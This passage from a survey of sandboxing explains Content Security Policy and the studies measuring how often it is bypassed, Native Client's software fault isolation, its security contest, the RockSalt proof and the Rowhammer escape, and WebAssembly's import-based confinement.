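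The fix came in version 3.10.5. Version 3.11.0 fixed another flaw that allowed a complete escape, also rated 9.8, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-24118*. In late September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) reported another critical flaw, in the code that decides which outside modules a guest may load. Socket recommends that users upgrade vm2 and run untrusted code under stronger isolation, such as containers.

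## Content Security Policy and how often deployed policies fail

Content Security Policy (CSP) defends against scripts that a page's owner never agreed to run, whereas ADsafe, FBJS and Caja confined scripts that the owner had agreed to run. A site sends the browser a policy describing which scripts its page may run, and the browser blocks all others. Firefox and Chromium shipped experimental versions in 2011. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined 26,011 different policies and found that 94.72% gave no protection against injected scripts.

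### Injected scripts and the policy header

CSP is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs with the site's authority. Suppose a shop's search page displays "No results for" followed by the search term, which it takes from the URL. An attacker sends customers a link in which the search term is a script. When a customer opens the link, the shop's server copies the script into the page, where it can steal the cookie that keeps the customer logged in or place orders in the customer's name.

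The proper repair is to neutralise the search term. CSP is there for the flaws that the shop's developers have missed. The server adds a header to its reply, for example this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
    default-src 'none';
    script-src 'self' https://maps.example.net;
    style-src 'self';
    img-src https:;
    frame-ancestors 'none';
    report-uri /csp-reports
```

Each line is a directive.

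- `default-src 'none'` blocks every type of resource that has no line of its own, such as fonts, video and plugins. Plugins matter because some of them, including Flash, could run scripts in the page.
- `script-src` allows script files from the shop's own origin and from one map service. It also blocks inline scripts, which are scripts written into the page itself, and functions such as `eval` that run text as code.
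- `style-src 'self'` allows style sheets from the shop's own origin.
- `img-src https:` allows images from any host, provided the connection is encrypted.
- `frame-ancestors 'none'` stops other sites from displaying the page in a frame, where they could trick a user into clicking on it.
- `report-uri` gives the address to which the browser reports violations.

If the attacker writes code directly into the search term, the browser blocks it as an inline script. If the attacker instead adds a tag that loads a script from another server, the browser blocks that script because the server isn't on the list. To get this protection, the shop's developers have to move their own inline code into separate files, since the browser can't distinguish it from the attacker's. They also have to rewrite event handlers, such as the `onclick="buy()"` attached to a button.

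A site can try out a policy in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations but blocks nothing.

CSP is a second line of defence. Researchers call a policy bypassable if it would fail to stop an attacker who had already found an injection flaw, so a site with a bypassable policy is vulnerable to this attack only if it also has such a flaw.

### What the 26,011 policies contained

Weichselbaum's team at Google used one of the company's search indexes, which covered about 106 billion pages from a billion hostnames. About 1.66 million hostnames (0.16%) sent a policy. A million of these belonged to five e-commerce systems that together used only a handful of policies. The researchers therefore ignored meaningless differences between policies, such as the order of the directives, and counted each distinct policy once.

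They then ran automated checks on three overlapping groups. The strict policies in the last column limit scripts and allow neither all inline scripts nor all hosts.

| | All distinct policies | Enforced policies that limit scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 26,011 | 22,425 | 2,437 |
| Allow all inline scripts | 84.38% | 87.63% | 0% |
| Allow scripts from any host | 22.12% | 21.48% | 0% |
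| Leave plugins unrestricted | 12.04% | 9.40% | 14.28% |
| List a host with exploitable content | 75.81% | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Bypassable in at least one way | 94.72% | 94.68% | 51.05% |

Most policy authors had disabled the protection themselves by adding the keyword `'unsafe-inline'`, which allows inline scripts, including any that an attacker injects. The researchers suspected that many sites were still rewriting their pages and needed the keyword in the meantime. Java administrators had similarly granted AllPermission to programs when they couldn't list the permissions those programs needed.

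The strict policies did not contain this mistake, yet attackers could still bypass half of them, usually because a listed host served something exploitable. Fourteen of the 15 most often listed hosts did. Twelve of those made any policy that listed them bypassable. The other two, both Google Analytics addresses, did so only if the policy also allowed `eval`, as about four in five did.

Counting distinct policies gives a carefully written policy on one small site as much weight as a policy shared by 600,000 online shops. The result was worse when the researchers counted hostnames instead. Of the hostnames with a policy, 99.34% had one that was useless against cross-site scripting.

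### How a listed host lets an attacker in

A common problem was JSONP, an old technique for fetching data from another origin. The page loads the data as a script and names one of its own functions in the address:

```
https://api.example.net/prices?callback=show
```

The server replies with `show({"tea": 3})`, which passes the data to the page's function `show`. An attacker who has found an injection flaw can add a script tag with the same address but with other code in place of `show`. The server puts that code at the start of its reply, and the browser runs it because the host is on the list. This makes the server a confused deputy, because whoever wrote the request can exploit the server's place on the list. In 39% of the cases that Weichselbaum and colleagues found, an attacker could run any code this way. In the rest, the attacker could only call existing functions, which the researchers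 considered equally harmful in practice.

AngularJS, a popular library for building web pages, caused a similar problem. It looks for expressions in a page's HTML and evaluates them. Even if a site has never used AngularJS, an attacker can load the library from a listed host and then inject HTML that contains malicious expressions. CSP doesn't block these expressions because the browser doesn't treat them as scripts.

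A JSONP endpoint or a copy of AngularJS doesn't endanger the host that serves it, so the host's owner has little reason to remove it. The owner may not know that other sites' policies depend on it.

The researchers treated every host with a copy of AngularJS as unsafe. Roth, Backes and Stock (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale*, objected that a file that looks like AngularJS may not work in an attack. They tried 2,349 files that their detection software had labelled as AngularJS, and only 1,399 worked. But this hardly changes the result for strict policies, because 968 of the 1,015 that listed an unsafe host were open to attack through JSONP alone.

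Longer lists failed more often. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and one listed 512. Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of the policies with 12 hosts. If each host independently has a probability *p* of serving something exploitable, a list of *n* hosts fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If listed hosts caused all the failures at *n* = 12, *p* is about 0.22, and a list of three hosts would fail about half the time.

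The lists in real policies aren't independent, because the same popular hosts appear on many of them. Attackers could bypass 68% of all policies using only the ten hosts most useful to them. But even if the owners of those ten had removed every JSONP service and copy of AngularJS, attackers could have bypassed 66% using the remaining hosts. People who wrote long lists may also have been less careful in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that length alone made their policies easier to bypass.

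### Why listing single files doesn't solve the problem

CSP's second version let developers allow a single file, such as `https://cdn.example.net/menu.js`, instead of a whole host. But when a listed host redirects the browser, the browser checks only the host of the new address and ignores the path. The standard relaxes the check to protect privacy, because a hostile page could otherwise use CSP to discover where another site had redirected the user.

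Some hosts, many of them in advertising and analytics, have open redirects, which forward the browser to any address named in the link. If a policy lists one of these hosts, an attacker can use its redirect to load any file on `cdn.example.net`, including a copy of AngularJS.

Roth and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 10,000 most popular sites. Only 248 had policies that restricted scripts and had no obvious hole. The researchers simulated an injection flaw on each site and bypassed 24 of the policies with AngularJS. Snapchat's policy allowed scripts only from its own origin and four Google hosts, but one of those hosts, `www.gstatic.com`, hosted a copy of AngularJS. This failure rate of about 10% is far below the 51% for strict policies in the Google study, partly because the researchers tried only one technique and counted only attacks that worked.

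They also asked what would happen if every popular site adopted a sensible policy. For 8,330 sites, they generated a list of allowed sources from the scripts that each site loaded, assuming that its developers had already dealt with all inline code. The policy allowed a single file if the site used only one from that host, and the whole host otherwise. Attackers could have bypassed 3,441 of these policies (41%), including 1,654 that they could have bypassed only through an open redirect. Since a program wrote these lists by a reasonable rule, carelessness can't explain the result. Sites depend on hosts that serve many unrelated files, and site developers have no practical way to find out what all those files do.

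### Trusting scripts instead of places

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that authors should stop listing hosts and identify the trusted scripts themselves. CSP already had two ways to do this, and the researchers proposed a third feature to make them practical. A policy of this kind can be short:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
    script-src 'nonce-r4Xk81' 'strict-dynamic';
    object-src 'none'

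<script nonce="r4Xk81" src="https://maps.example.net/map.js"></script>
```

The value `r4Xk81` is a nonce, a random value that the server generates for each reply (real ones should be much longer). The server puts it in the header and in the tag of each script that the developer trusts, and the browser runs only scripts whose tags carry it. An attacker who injects a script tag can't guess the nonce, so the browser blocks the script even if it comes from `maps.example.net`. The nonce works somewhat like Hardy's capability, because a script gets the right to run by carrying a token rather than by coming from a trusted address.

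A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a script's text, and the policy lists the hashes of the permitted scripts. Changing even one character of a script changes its hash, so the developer has to update the policy after every edit. Hashes therefore suit scripts that stay the same.

Many trusted scripts load further scripts that lack the nonce. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` extends trust to any script that a trusted script adds to the page. It also makes the browser ignore any list of allowed hosts.

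Google's Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users, needed fewer policy changes with nonces than with a list of allowed hosts. Its developers began with a host list in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which led to a JSONP service. After the developers switched to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, they had made no further changes by the time of the 2016 paper. Google was testing its own proposal on an application whose scripts already carried nonces, so other sites could expect more work.

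The researchers acknowledged that nonces have limits. An attacker who can insert text inside a trusted script, or change the address from which it loads another script, can still run code. Event handlers can't carry nonces, so developers still have to rewrite them. The researchers nevertheless expected nonces to stop a large majority of cross-site scripting attacks, based on an analysis of hundreds of flaws at Google.

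### Script gadgets and repeated nonces

A script gadget is a piece of harmless code, often in a popular library, that turns other parts of a page into running scripts. AngularJS contains one. Roth and colleagues describe another in jQuery, a library for changing web pages, that defeats `'strict-dynamic'`:

1. The attacker injects an element that contains a script tag without a nonce. The browser blocks the script.
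2. One of the page's trusted scripts uses jQuery's `html` function to copy the element's contents to another part of the page.
3. jQuery finds the script tag in the copied text and creates a new script element from it.
4. The browser runs the new script, because a trusted script added it.

The trusted script is again a confused deputy, and `'strict-dynamic'` gives it more authority to misuse. The researchers found copies of jQuery on 9,242 sites, but the attack works only if a page passes attacker-controlled text to such a function. It is therefore a narrower weakness than a listed host with a JSONP service, which an attacker can exploit from any page with an injection flaw.

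Servers can also undermine nonces by reusing them. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, crawled the 50,000 most popular sites and found 2,271 that used nonces. They requested each page twice, and 598 of the sites (26%) repeated a nonce. To find the cause, they added a random parameter to the address, which usually stops a cache from returning a stored copy, and looked for signs of caching in the reply. On 342 sites, the server's own code reused the nonce. On the other 256, the server generated new nonces, but a cache stored the page and sent the same copy to later visitors.

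On 561 of the 598 sites, visitors with different cookies received the same nonce, so an attacker could visit the site and read it. Golinelli and colleagues call this equivalent to `'unsafe-inline'`, which is fair when the server keeps repeating the nonce. They explain that the attack is harder when only a cache repeats it, because the stored copy doesn't contain the attacker's text. The attacker then needs a flaw in code that adds text to the page after it has reached the browser. The clearest failures are therefore among the 342 sites where the server repeats the nonce, about 15% of those using nonces.

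Another eight sites put invalid characters in their nonces, so browsers blocked the inline scripts that those nonces were supposed to allow.

### Years of maintenance

*Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, uses the Internet Archive's copies of 10,000 popular sites to trace how their policies changed from 2012 to 2018. By the end, 1,032 sites enforced a policy, but only 421 used it to limit scripts. The others used CSP for simpler jobs, such as requiring encrypted connections or controlling which sites could display their pages in frames. Almost 90% of the policies that limited scripts still contained `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce or hash to override it. Only 5% of the sites that limited scripts in 2018 used nonces.

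Airbnb took more than three years to arrive at a list of sites allowed to supply scripts. It began testing a policy in report-only mode in November 2014, with 17 outside sources of scripts. One day in March 2015 there were 21, and the next day Airbnb allowed every host with an encrypted connection. Between May 2015 and December 2017 it changed its enforced policy 222 times to keep the hashes of its inline scripts up to date, but the policy still let any host with an encrypted connection supply scripts. In March 2018 Airbnb settled on an enforced list of 33 sites.

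Of 449 sites that tested a script policy in report-only mode, only 130 went on to enforce one. GitHub managed to enforce a policy by moving its scripts to its own servers until `script-src` needed only one entry. It never used `'unsafe-inline'`.

A list of hosts can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. Roth and colleagues checked the domain names on 373 sites' lists and found that 50 sites (13%) had at some point trusted a name that an attacker might exploit. Some names had expired, so anyone could have bought them. Others contained typing errors, such as `optmster.com`, which Experian's policy listed for seven months. The remaining names resolved to private network addresses, which let an attacker on the same local network as the victim supply the script. Dropbox's otherwise exemplary policy listed one of these names for three months.

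### What developers find difficult

For *12 Angry Developers* (2021), Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed twelve web developers who had worked with CSP and gave them a small application to protect, which contained inline scripts, event handlers and two libraries from other hosts. Ten allowed the libraries' entire hosts, and one allowed only the specific files. None used nonces for the libraries, although the researchers considered this the easiest and safest solution.

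The guides the developers consulted help explain this. A prominent one presented nonces as a way to allow inline scripts, without mentioning that they also work for files from other hosts. Programs that generate policies likewise produced lists of hosts. Some developers used nonces for inline scripts and were puzzled when nonces failed for event handlers. Hashes can allow event handlers in some browsers, but only together with the keyword `'unsafe-hashes'`, which deterred four developers.

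Ten of the twelve participants also mentioned a lack of time, money or knowledge. Violation reports were less useful than they should have been because browser extensions add their own code to pages and cause false alarms. One developer described a faulty policy that produced hundreds of reports per page and overwhelmed the server collecting them. The study explains why competent developers keep writing lists that researchers had already shown to be unsafe, but with only twelve participants, most of them in Germany, it can't show how common each difficulty is.

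*Web Execution Bundles* (2025) reports that Marius Steffens and colleagues found 86% of sites could not use CSP without `'unsafe-inline'`, because scripts on their pages added inline event handlers. A site's developers can rewrite their own handlers, but they can't easily change an advertising firm's script.

### Adoption since then

CSP has become more common, but mostly for purposes other than limiting scripts. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac reports that 21.9% of sites send a policy, up from 18.5% a year earlier. The most common directives upgrade connections to HTTPS and control which sites can frame a page. Among policies with a `script-src` directive, 92% contain `'unsafe-inline'`, about 20% use nonces and about 10% use `'strict-dynamic'`.

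The 92% figure overstates the share of sites without protection. Current browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when a policy also has a nonce or a hash, so careful authors may include it to support older browsers. Even if every policy with a nonce also has the keyword, about 72% of policies have the keyword without a nonce. A few of these may be safe because they use hashes. Nonces have become much more common since 2016, when fewer than 1% of policies had one, but most sites that try to limit scripts still appear to let injected scripts run.

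Report URI's *ten years of web security* (2026) found `'unsafe-inline'` in 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026, a lower share than the Almanac's, and nonces in 24.7%. Its percentages cover all policies, including the many that don't limit scripts, so the lower figure doesn't show a sudden improvement.

The best sign that nonces work at scale comes from Google. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* states that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and attributes the fall to Google's adoption of CSP. Report URI sells CSP monitoring services, and the percentage could also have fallen because Google paid more for other kinds of flaws. Still, the fall is large and consistent with what Google's researchers had predicted from their records of past flaws.

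## Native Client: checking machine code before it runs

ADsafe, FBJS and Caja restricted scripts run by the browser's JavaScript engine. Google's Native Client let web pages run machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. Google wanted web applications to simulate physics, decode video and draw games at nearly the speed of installed software, and to reuse existing C and C++ libraries. Microsoft's ActiveX already let pages run machine code, but it relied on signatures and on users' judgement of the signers, which attackers commonly exploited. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that checks each program against a short list of rules and refuses to run any program that breaks one, without asking the user to decide.

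### Software fault isolation

An operating system usually confines a program by running it in its own process. Software fault isolation confines code within a process by restricting its instructions, so that the code can access only its own memory and jump only to approved locations. Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced the technique in 1993 for processors whose instructions all have the same length. They reserved certain registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) for addresses and ensured that these always pointed into the confined code's own memory.

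The method didn't work for the x86 processors in most personal computers, as McCamant and Morrisett explain in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*. An x86 instruction can be anything from one to 15 bytes long, and if a jump lands in the middle of one, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, much as a reader who starts "skill" one letter late gets "kill". A checker that reads the program from the beginning would miss this second instruction, which could be harmful. McCamant and Morrisett solved the problem by dividing the code into blocks of equal size and letting computed jumps go only to the start of a block, an approach Google adopted.

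### The rules for a guest program

Slightly condensed, Native Client's rules for the 32-bit x86 are:

1. The guest can't change its code after loading.
2. The code starts at a fixed address, and halt instructions fill the rest of its last memory page.
3. Reading from the start, one instruction after another, finds every valid instruction.
4. No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.
5. A direct jump, whose target is written in the code, leads to an instruction found in that reading.
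6. An indirect jump, whose target the guest computes while running, uses a masking sequence.

The rules also forbid instructions that call the operating system or change the segment registers, which the 32-bit x86 uses to limit memory access to a chosen range. Native Client used these registers to confine the guest to 256 megabytes, so the processor blocked every read or write outside that area without extra instructions in the guest.

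Native Client forbids even the ordinary return instruction, because it takes its destination from memory, where another thread of the guest could change the address between the check and the return. Instead, the compiler puts the return address in a register, which other threads can't alter, and uses a masked jump. Wang and Zheng guard against the same trick with network addresses.

### A masked jump

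Suppose that the guest has computed a jump target and stored it in the register `eax`. Instead of jumping there at once, it must use two instructions:

```
and %eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp *%eax
```

The first instruction sets the last five bits of the target address to zero, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32. The second jumps to the result.

Suppose a hostile guest program tries to jump to address 74,583. That address is 23 bytes into a block, in the middle of a long instruction whose last bytes would run as a forbidden call to the operating system.

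| | Address | Last eight binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Target the guest wants | 74,583 | 0101 0111 |
| Mask | | 1110 0000 |
| Target after masking | 74,560 | 0100 0000 |

The guest lands at 74,560, the start of a block (2,330 × 32). In a properly compiled program the mask changes nothing, because the compiler has already placed the target of every indirect jump at the start of a block. A guest could skip the mask by jumping straight to the second instruction, so both instructions must be in the same block, and the validator (the program that checks the rules) rejects any direct jump to the second one.

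Yee and colleagues prove that these rules keep the guest on checked instructions. Let *S* be the set of addresses where the validator found an instruction. From an instruction in *S*, the guest can move on in three ways:

- It continues with the following instruction, which the validator found in the same reading.
- It makes a direct jump, and the validator has already confirmed that the target is in *S*.
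- It makes an indirect jump. The segment registers keep the target within the code and the mask makes it a multiple of 32. Since no instruction crosses such a boundary, an instruction in *S* starts there.

A guest that starts in *S* therefore never leaves it. The proof doesn't cover hardware exceptions, such as those caused by trying to read forbidden memory, so Native Client ends a program that causes one.

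### What the host had to trust, and what the rules cost

The validator had fewer than 600 C statements and checked about 30 megabytes of code per second. It examined the finished machine code, so nobody had to trust the compiler. A compiler bug could make a guest program malfunction or fail the check, but it couldn't get unsafe code past a correct validator. Google adapted the gcc compiler and its companion tools by changing fewer than 1,000 lines, and other people could adapt their own compilers.

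The validator came close to the small checker that Anderson had asked for, but it was only one part of Native Client. In January 2011, Austin's *Native Client is Widely Misunderstood (And What Google Should Do About It)* counted about 155,000 lines in the project's source directory, compared with 363,000 for Mozilla's JavaScript engine. The host did not have to trust all of this code, but it did have to trust the program loader, the browser plugin and the service runtime. The runtime provided memory, threads and messages, which the guest requested through fixed entry points. It gave the guest no access to the user's files and no direct network connections. A guest that needed the network had to go through the page's JavaScript, under the browser's usual restrictions.

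Yee and colleagues measured the cost of the rules on 16 standard benchmark programs. The average slowdown was under 5%, but it varied widely.

| Program | Slowdown | Growth in code size |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, which compresses files | −0.7% | 9.2% |
| gcc, a compiler | 9.0% | 57.5% |
| crafty, which plays chess | 12% | 17.5% |
| perlbmk, which runs Perl programs | 13% | 50.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from alignment. The compiler fills gaps between instructions with padding, so the code grows and less of it fits in the processor's cache. The game Quake ran at about 143 frames per second both with and without the rules. These tests left out the overhead of an outer sandbox that intercepted calls to the operating system. A stricter technique, which limits each jump to its own list of targets, slowed programs by 15% on average. Google didn't need that precision, since it didn't matter which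 checked instruction a guest jumped to.

Native Client needed different rules on 64-bit x86 because it could no longer rely on segment registers. In *Google Native Client Sandboxing*, cnlelema quotes slowdowns of 7% on 64-bit x86 and under 5% on ARM.

### The 2009 contest

Google's early tests with random instructions and altered programs exposed critical defects in the validator. In 2009 the company offered cash prizes to outsiders who could find more. More than 600 people entered, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). Edward Felten chaired the jury and Dan Wallach served on it; both had helped to break Java's first applet sandbox. Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 reports from the five winning teams. Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes submitted 12 of them and took first prize.

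Hawkes (2009), in *Exploiting Native Client*, sorts the pair's discoveries by component:

- The validator looked for a dangerous modifier in front of short jump instructions but overlooked it in front of longer ones.
- A guest could change a processor setting that controls the direction in which memory is copied. The trusted runtime didn't reset it, so its own copying then ran backwards and corrupted its memory.
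- The runtime mishandled requests to release memory.
- The browser plugin miscalculated sizes and confused one type of object with another. Merely visiting a hostile page could let an attacker run code in the browser.

The second-place team also found memory errors, such as code that deleted the same object twice. Most of these mistakes were in the trusted code around the validator. None contradicted the proof about masked jumps, which relied on the validator enforcing the rules correctly and did not cover the runtime or the plugin.

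Google took the absence of major architectural flaws as evidence that it could make Native Client safe enough for widespread use. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2009) was less impressed. He compared the verdict with that of an American defence study, which had also reported no show-stopping flaws in NetTop, a system that separated virtual machines. Hawkes quotes Aitel's view that being unable to deliver a secure implementation is itself an architectural flaw. As with Anderson's hired attackers, the failure to find such flaws proved little. The contest was more useful for locating weak code, and Google responded by strengthening the outer sandbox and reviewing the weak parts again.

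### RockSalt: a validator with a proof

Greg Morrisett, another of the judges, told The Register (2011) that Native Client had become "pretty robust", but that security holes in the validator were a particular worry. A year later, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues presented a replacement validator in *RockSalt*. They had proved its core correct with Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

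Google's validator decoded instructions and enforced the rules in the same code, which made it hard to tell exactly what it accepted. RockSalt instead has patterns for three kinds of permitted code (instructions that don't jump, direct jumps, and masked jumps) and rejects everything else. A generator turns the patterns into tables, which a short loop uses to scan the guest's code. RockSalt then checks that an instruction starts at every 32nd byte and at the target of every direct jump.

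The researchers call a state locally safe if the segment registers have their original values, the code is still what the validator checked, and the next instruction is one that matched a pattern. They proved that from any locally safe state, the guest reaches another after one or two instructions. It can take two because a masked jump consists of two instructions. Repeating this argument for the whole run shows that the guest never reads or writes outside its data area and never runs code of its own that the validator hasn't checked. This holds only if the loader has first put code and data in separate areas and set the segment registers correctly.

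The proof applies to a model of the processor that the researchers wrote, just as the proof for ADsafe depended on a model of the browser. The model can decode over 130 instructions and defines the behaviour of over 70, out of more than 1,000 in the x86. It leaves out floating-point arithmetic, concurrency, interrupts and the tables that map a program's memory. RockSalt therefore couldn't accept ordinary physics simulations, and the proof doesn't cover guests with several threads, which Native Client allowed.

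The researchers tested the model against a real processor on over 10 million executed instructions. The tests with compiled programs missed one error, a wrong bit in the encoding of one form of a common instruction, because compilers seldom produce that form. The researchers found the error only when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes can be decoded in two ways.

The checker takes about 80 lines in Coq's language, and the proofs take another 10,000. For use in a browser, the researchers translated the checker by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C. The proof doesn't cover this translation, so users have to trust it, along with the C compiler. The team ran their checker and Google's validator on over 2,000 small generated programs, and the two always gave the same result. Google's validator was longer, at 600 statements, partly because it also handled floating-point instructions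 and identified the processor.

RockSalt was also fast, checking a program generated from about 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's validator. The two were equally fast on small programs. An earlier proved checker for ARM processors took about two and a half hours for 300 instructions, because it built a new proof for each program. Morrisett and colleagues proved RockSalt correct once, after which it only had to look up bytes in tables to check each program.

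A proof of this kind rules out errors like the overlooked modifier in the contest, but not the errors in the plugin or the runtime, because the theorem covers only the guest's own instructions and not the trusted code that the guest calls.

### Rowhammer

Both Yee's proof and RockSalt's assume the hardware works as described. Yee's team had already found instructions that froze some processors until someone switched the machine off and on, and had tightened the rules to exclude them. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that faulty memory could let a guest escape the sandbox even if the validator worked correctly.

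They used a defect called Rowhammer, which they found in some of the laptops they tested. When a program rapidly accesses one row of a memory chip many times, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Native Client stopped guests from writing to their own code, but a flipped bit changes the code without any write. It can turn an instruction the validator approved into one it would have rejected. Seaborn, who worked on Native Client, built a working escape from the 64-bit version this way.

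Google responded by also forbidding the instruction that the attack used to bypass the processor's cache and access the memory chip each time. This was easy because Native Client already inspected every instruction. Operating systems had no way to deny the same instruction to ordinary programs, and the researchers used it in a second attack to take control of a Linux machine. Google's repair blocked one known way of causing the flips but did not fix the underlying defect, and the researchers warned that other ways might exist.

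RockSalt's theorem was about 32-bit code, but its model also assumes that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. The theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't apply to a computer whose memory behaves differently. Spectre later showed that another assumption about hardware was false.

### Why Google abandoned Native Client

Google gave up Native Client for reasons largely unrelated to these attacks. The first version ran only on x86 processors, whereas a normal web page works on any device. In 2013 Google introduced Portable Native Client (PNaCl), which let developers publish programs in an intermediate form that Chrome translated into machine code for the user's processor. The Tom's Hardware article *Chrome To Deprecate 'PNaCl,' Embrace New 'WebAssembly' Standard* lists ARM, MIPS and x86 among the supported processors. PNaCl reduced the dependence on one processor,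 but other browsers now needed the translator too in order to run these programs.

It would also have needed Pepper, Native Client's host interface. Hawkes had pointed out in 2009 that a guest had to be allowed to do enough to attract popular applications, but not so much that it was no longer secure. *Thoughts on asm.js vs PNaCl*, by greggman, describes how Pepper grew into a large collection of functions for graphics, sound, networking and file access. Web pages already had their own functions for many of these tasks, so a browser maker would have had to maintain two sets. Mozilla helped develop Pepper at first but later stopped.

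O'Callahan (2017), a former Mozilla engineer, recalled that other browser makers would have had to work out Pepper's behaviour, including its bugs, from Chromium, or import large amounts of Google's code and keep up with every change. When outside developers offered to add Native Client and Pepper to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, Apple's engineer Oliver Hunt objected to the burden of maintaining them. In *Pepper and NaCl supporting (prototype)*, Hunt (2013) also said he knew of no work to specify either one formally. O'Callahan (2013) argued that PNaCl and Pepper met none of Google's own conditions for new features in its browser engine, such as proposing a draft to a standards group.

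The technical objection was sound, although Mozilla and Apple competed with Google and may have had other motives. Morrisett's team could build a new validator because the rules fit on a page, but nobody could have rebuilt Pepper from a description that short. Mozilla instead developed asm.js, a subset of JavaScript that browsers could compile into fast machine code and that used the web's existing functions.

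In *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (May 2017), Nelson announced that Google would concentrate on WebAssembly, a successor to PNaCl that several browser makers supported. Nelson acknowledged that PNaCl had not worked well across browsers and that few people used it. Google first planned to remove PNaCl from the open web in early 2018, then postponed this to the second quarter of 2019, according to its *WebAssembly Migration Guide*.

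Chrome extensions and apps kept Native Client for longer. Dunk (2023), in *PSA*, announced that support for extensions outside ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, would end with Chrome 117 that September. According to Google's *ChromeOS 132 Release Notes* (2025), support on consumer devices would end in January 2025, and ChromeOS 138, due in July, would be the last version with any support. In July 2025, Schuff reported in *Remove Native Client support* (2025) that the removal from Chromium was complete and proposed removing Native Client from the LLVM compiler project as well. Schools and businesses on ChromeOS's long-term support channel could still use version 138 until 21 April 2026, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

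## WebAssembly: what a module can do and what its host must decide

WebAssembly replaced Native Client as the way to run compiled C and C++ programs in a browser. Its designers left the host interface out of the core language, so browser makers didn't have to adopt an interface like Native Client's Pepper. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files, the network or the web page. It can affect the outside world only through the functions and data that the host shares with it, so the host sets the security policy by choosing what to share.

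### How the format confines a program

Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues first presented WebAssembly's design in 2017 and describe it again in *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (2018). A program arrives as a module, a file that contains functions, variables and usually a block of memory. The browser validates the module before running it.

Validation relies on types. The original version of WebAssembly has only four: 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers. Instructions take their inputs from a stack and leave their results on it. For example, `i32.add` takes two 32-bit integers and leaves one. The validator can therefore track the types on the stack at every point while reading a function only once. If a function tries to add when the stack holds only one number, the validator rejects the module. Rossberg and colleagues measured validation speeds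 of 75 to 150 megabytes per second. The validation rules fit on one page of formal notation, whereas those for Java bytecode take 150 pages.

WebAssembly also restricts jumps. A function's instructions form nested blocks, and a jump can lead only to the end of an enclosing block or, if that block is a loop, to its beginning. A guest can't jump into the middle of an instruction, so WebAssembly doesn't need Native Client's masks and 32-byte boundaries. To call a function chosen at run time, a guest gives the function's position in a table. The engine (the software that runs the module) checks that the function there has the expected type and stops the program if it doesn't.

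The guest keeps most of its data in linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from zero. The engine has to stop any access beyond the end of this array. On 64-bit computers it can do this without explicit checks by reserving 8 gigabytes (2³³ bytes) of address space and marking the unused part as inaccessible, so that the processor catches any stray access. This is enough space because an address is the sum of a 32-bit number and a constant of at most 32 bits, which is always below 2³³. The code, the return addresses and the engine's own data are stored outside linear memory, so the guest can't overwrite them.

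WebAssembly's designers proved that the language is type-sound, but their proof doesn't cover the engines that implement it. Unlike Native Client, a WebAssembly engine validates a module before compiling it, so the engine's compiler is part of the trusted computing base.

### A module with one import

This module imports a single function:

```
(module
  (import "host" "log" (func $log (param i32 i32)))
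  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (data (i32.const 0) "order received")
  (func (export "run")
    i32.const 0
    i32.const 14
    call $log))
```

The second line names a function, `log`, that the host must supply. It takes two integers, which the host interprets as the position and length of a text in the module's memory. The next two lines create one page of memory (64 kilobytes) and put a 14-character text at its start. When the host calls `run`, the module places 0 and 14 on the stack and calls `log`.

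The module can't open a file or a network connection, because WebAssembly has no instruction for either. By itself it can only compute, though it could compute forever and waste the processor's time. Anything else it can do depends on what `log` does.

| What the host supplies as `log` | What a hostile module could do with it |
|---|---|
| A function that shows the text in a status line | Display a misleading message |
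| A function that appends the text to a log file | Forge entries or fill the disk |
| A function that runs the text as a shell command | Anything that the host's user may do |

All three functions have the same type, so the module passes validation in each case. Suppose a module imports functions *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, and let *E*(*f*ᵢ) be the set of operations that *f*ᵢ can perform over all possible arguments. The module's row in the access matrix is then *E*(*f*₁) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*f*ₙ). The module can do nothing outside this union, but the union can be very large even when the module imports only one function. *Security model*, the documentation of a small WebAssembly runtime for the Erlang language, calls the set of imports "the part the runtime cannot check for you".

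Many modules on the web import functions that could matter for security. *The Promise and Pitfalls of WebAssembly* (2025) examined 4,606 different modules and found that 1,086 (23.6%) imported at least one function whose name suggested it could access files, the network or the page, run commands, or load more code. The count misses functions whose names the developers had removed or disguised, and it may include harmless ones, because a name doesn't show what the host's function actually does.

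### Granting files and connections through WASI

Outside the browser, most programs need files, clocks and network connections. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions for using them. According to WASI.dev's *Security*, a WASI program has no "ambient authority", meaning that it doesn't inherit the permissions of the user who starts it.

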